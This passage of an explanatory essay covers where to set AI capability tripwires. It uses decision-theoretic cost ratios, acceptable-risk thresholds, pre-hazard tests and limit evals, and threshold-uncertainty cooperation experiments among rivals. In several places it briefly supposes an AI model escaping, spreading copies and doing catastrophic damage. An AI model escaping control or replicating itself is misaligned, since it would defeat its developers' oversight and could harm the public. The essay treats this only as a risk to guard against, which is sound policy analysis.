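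F(x) = a/(a + b).

If acting too early and acting too late are equally bad, the developer should act when there is a 50% chance that models have passed the jump. If acting too late is 9 times as bad, it should act at 10%, and if 99 times as bad, at 1%. Shops use the same rule to decide how many newspapers to stock when they don't know how many they will sell.

The ability at which that probability is reached depends on how uncertain the developer is about where the jump occurs. In the table, the best guess for the jump is 40 hours, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve measured in doublings.

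| Standard deviation of the guess | Lateness costs the same | 9 times as much | 99 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a doubling | 40 hours | 26 hours | 18 hours |
| One doubling | 40 hours | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| Two doublings | 40 hours | 7 hours | 1.6 hours |

These are the points at which safeguards must be working, so the tripwire has to be lower. Allowing the 11 months from the first example, safeguards that must be working at 16 hours need a tripwire at about two and a half hours. If being late is 9 times as bad as being early, and better research reduces the standard deviation from two doublings to one, safeguards can start about five months later at the same level of caution.

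The probability at which safeguards are worth adopting depends on who applies the rule. Righetti estimated that AI help with biological weapons could add about $100 billion a year in expected damage, or some $8 billion a month. If safeguards cost $1 billion a month in lost benefits, the rule sets the threshold for acting at a probability of about 11%. A company that bears the full cost of safeguards but expects to bear only a tenth of the damage would wait until the probability reached 55%.

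The rule also assumes that harm builds up steadily after the jump. An escaped model might instead do all its damage at once. If crossing costs a fixed amount K, the developer should stop where

f(x)/(1 − F(x)) = a/K.

Here f(x) is the probability density of the jump at x, so the left side is the chance per doubling that the next small step sets off the catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. Suppose the jump is equally likely at any point in the four doublings between 10 and 160 hours. That chance is 25% per doubling at 10 hours and rises from there. If the catastrophe is more than four times as bad as acting one doubling too early, safeguards should therefore be ready at 10 hours, the bottom of the range.

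### If the danger rises smoothly

When danger rises smoothly, a developer can miss the best location by a little and lose almost nothing. Suppose it costs $1 billion to have safeguards one doubling earlier, and the expected harm from doing without them doubles each time the horizon doubles. The total cost is lowest where a small further delay adds as much harm as it saves in cost. Say this happens at 40 hours. If safeguards start d doublings later than that, the extra cost in billions of dollars is

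(2^d − 1)/ln 2 − d.

The table compares this with a jump at 40 hours where each doubling of lateness costs $9 billion.

| Ability at which safeguards start | Extra cost, smooth rise | Extra cost, jump at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | $280 million | $1 billion |
| 34 hours | $20 million | $250 million |
| 40 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 48 hours | $20 million | $2.3 billion |
| 80 hours | $440 million | $9 billion |
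| 160 hours | $2.3 billion | $18 billion |

On a smooth curve, doubling a small error in the tripwire's placement roughly quadruples the resulting loss, so there is little point in arguing over whether to set it at 38 hours or 42. Misplacing it by a factor of four is still a serious error.

If there is a jump but nobody knows where, the expected loss is also fairly flat around its minimum, because it averages over many possible locations. A developer can therefore set the tripwire at a round number near the optimum in either case. But with a jump, a developer whose tripwire turns out to be on the wrong side suffers the full loss.

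A smooth rise in danger is also a reason to strengthen safeguards in several steps. Suppose the ideal strength of the safeguards rises evenly from 0 to 100 as models improve. A single tripwire that switches them from 0 to 100 halfway is wrong by 25 points on average and by 50 at worst. Three tripwires that raise the strength from 0 to 33, then 67, then 100 are wrong by about 8 points on average and 17 at worst. If danger instead jumped at a known point, one tripwire would be enough, because partial safeguards below that point would have nothing to protect against.

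When we don't know where a jump will occur, steps are useful again, because the cost-ratio rule sets a separate probability threshold for each response. If missing the danger is 999 times as bad as testing too early, extra tests should begin when the probability of danger is only 0.1%. Halting too early does far more harm than testing too early, so a halt should wait for stronger evidence.

Koessler and colleagues list several responses short of a halt, such as running more tests, or telling the board or a regulator, who might have the right to veto a release. They also note that many industries use two risk thresholds. Between the two, a duty like ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") requires operators to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

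### From an acceptable risk to a line

All these calculations need a point of danger. On a smooth curve, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept and derive the point from that, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of outbreak risk, and the median forecasts show how this could work for biological weapons. If a regulator accepted a yearly risk of up to 0.5%, drawing straight lines between the medians would put the point of danger where 15% of novices with AI can finish the core laboratory tasks. At 1%, it would be about 38% of novices.

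This method works whether or not there is a natural threshold, but the choice of acceptable risk matters less if the risk jumps. Suppose it jumped from 0.3% to 2% when novices' success rate reached 25%. A regulator who accepted a risk of up to 0.5% and one who accepted up to 1% would then both put the point of danger at 25%. If the risk rose smoothly, they would put it at different success rates.

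A limit on risk must also specify what it covers. Koessler and colleagues give the example of American rocket launches, which used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer accepted a 0.1% risk from each of four capabilities, it would be accepting an overall risk of almost 0.4%.

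The main weakness of the method is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies have a reason to make them low. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate among separate assessors, so that one judges how much a model helps with planning an attack and another how much it helps with obtaining materials. That would make it harder for anyone to adjust their part to reach a preferred total. They still want companies to use risk estimates when setting capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for them.

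In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, are more doubtful that such estimates will produce a clear line, noting that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range. They treat thresholds as cut points and recommend "good, not perfect" ones with a margin of safety. They also want developers to compare each model with a suitable baseline and set the limits with outside groups. Their list of intolerable risks includes discrimination and economic disruption, which can build up across many AI systems without any single model crossing a line. For such harms, a tripwire on one model's ability would probably miss most of the problem, and a running measure of the damage would fit better.

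In a later Berkeley paper, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found that companies' thresholds for cyberattacks typically lack a basis in specific threats. They recommend combining uncertain evidence with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked causes and effects that show how the probability of each event depends on its causes. Their worked example is phishing, in which attackers trick people with fake messages.

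Suppose that, in a simple invented network, 20% of people fall for a convincing message and 5% for a clumsy one. If an attacker writes convincing messages 30% of the time, 9.5% of targets are fooled. If AI raises that share to 80%, 17% are fooled. A regulator that wanted to keep the figure below 15% would have to act before the share of convincing messages reached 67%. If better email filters then stopped half of all messages, an attacker using the same AI would fool only 8.5% of targets, and the regulator could set the tripwire higher.

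After a test, a developer can use the same mathematics to update the probability that a model is dangerous. Suppose the probability is 20% beforehand, and the test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to 69%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 3%. At 3%, a developer whose threshold for acting is 10% could go ahead, but one whose threshold is 1% could not, even though they agree about the evidence.

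Jackson and colleagues describe a threshold as the transition from tolerable to intolerable risk. The networks in these examples give probabilities that change smoothly, with no natural threshold, so somebody has to choose the number that counts as intolerable. A network could represent a jump if an attack were impossible without one particular step. The results are also only as accurate as the probabilities put into the network. To learn that a test catches 90% of dangerous models, researchers would need a collection of models they already knew to be dangerous, and for most catastrophic abilities they have none.

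### Cheap tests first, hard tests later

A tripwire set several doublings below the dangerous level needs a test that developers can run often. METR's template uses cheap, standard tests for this. It calls for "pre-hazard thresholds", which are scores well below those of human experts and the leading models at the time. On a test of questions about laboratory protocols, for example, experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 73%. The template leaves the threshold blank for the developer to fill in.

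If a model reaches any of these scores, the developer must test it more thoroughly and put safeguards in place for any dangerous ability it can't rule out. The developer has four weeks from the start of those tests to confirm that its security is good enough. If it can't, it must stop developing more capable models until it can.

Developers can use pre-hazard thresholds whether dangerous capabilities have natural thresholds or lie on a continuum, because pre-hazard thresholds are meant to be far below the dangerous level in either case. They will produce many false alarms. If a developer runs ten independent tests and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 40% chance of at least one. These false alarms are acceptable because the first response to an alarm is only more testing.

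Tests that are easy to run stop being useful once models pass them, as Anthropic found in biology. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For biological weapons, a limit eval might check whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyberattacks, experts from a typical state programme could use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to take part. One precedent is the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked new physics PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without secret information.

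Karnofsky thinks a developer whose model passes a limit eval should assume a strong possibility of danger and act. Passing would not prove that the model is dangerous in the real world, but no remaining practical test could show that it was safe. Limit evals also help in designing cheaper tests, which can check for individual skills that the limit eval requires.

Such a test comes too late to be the only tripwire. In the first example, a six-month test would let ability grow for 17 months instead of 11, so the line would have to be set at about 2 hours instead of 6. A developer can avoid most of this delay by starting work on the safeguard when a model crosses the line on the easier tests, without waiting for the result of the hard one.

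Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats that are plausible, could arrive fairly soon, could do at least tens of billions of dollars of damage, and require difficult safeguards, since developers can adopt easy ones immediately. He mostly treats tripwires as cut points on a continuum, and offers example figures that others can adjust to the risk they will tolerate. His tripwire for AI research is a partial exception, because one way to cross it is to do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost, which is close to a natural end point.

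### When rivals have to respect the same line

A well-placed tripwire may achieve little if competitors ignore it. Economists have studied a similar problem in climate talks, where countries can avoid a catastrophe only if enough of them cut their emissions. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) turned this problem into a game for 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten and were not told it was about the climate.

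Each player had €11 to spend on up to 20 chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each player. If the pool fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15, which came partly out of a separate €20 they could not spend. Players first made non-binding proposals for a group target and non-binding pledges of their own contributions, then decided in private how much to give.

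When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups reached it. When they knew only that it was between 100 and 200, 16 of 20 groups gave too little to have any chance of reaching it. The other four had at best a 20% chance, and all of them failed when a computerised wheel picked the threshold. Groups with the uncertain threshold proposed higher targets than groups that knew it, about 167 chips on average, but contributed fewer than 80. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, between €10 and €20, did not have this effect.

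The incentives explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips, a player who gives none saves €6 but loses €15.75. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200 and everyone else gives 20, a player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, loses 5 cents from the pool and raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which costs 15 cents on average. The player gains 80 cents on average, so everyone is tempted to hold back.

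By the same calculation, cooperation can be stable only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, using five ranges and ten groups for each.

| Where players knew the threshold to be | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
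|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The first and last rows match results from 2012 so closely that they may come from the same groups rather than from an independent repeat.

Uncertainty does less damage when people can watch each other over time. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round version in groups of six. Groups had a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe when they knew the threshold was $120, and a 42% chance when it could be anything up to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range was narrower. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156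 did not help (38%). Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 seemed to help (61%), but with ten groups in each condition, the improvement could have been chance. Only two of the ten groups given this narrowest range paid the full $132 that would have made them safe.

AI developers differ from these players in ways that mostly make cooperation harder. The players all stood to lose the same amount, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the companies. Players also saw exactly what the others had given, while developers can hide much of what they train. And generous players could make up for a selfish one, but careful developers can't make up for one whose model escapes and spreads. If five developers each have an independent 95% chance of respecting a line, the chance that all five do is 77%. But there are only a few leading developers and they deal with each other repeatedly,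 which should make trust easier than among ten strangers who play once.

The experiments suggest that a natural threshold helps rivals cooperate only if they can locate it precisely. A population of AI copies grows when its reproduction number is above 1, but nobody can say with much precision which model would achieve that. Even an uncertain threshold may be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players cooperated more when they had one.

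A cut point is easy to locate, but a company that crosses it slightly suffers no catastrophe, so fear of crossing it can't keep rivals behind it. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that countries create a penalty themselves when there is no clear natural one. The treaty that protects the ozone layer did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. In their game with a threshold between 100 and 200, a fine of more than 80 cents for each chip a player withheld would have removed the gain from holding back when everyone else gave the full amount. An agreed line for AI developers would need a similar penalty and someone able to check who had crossed it.
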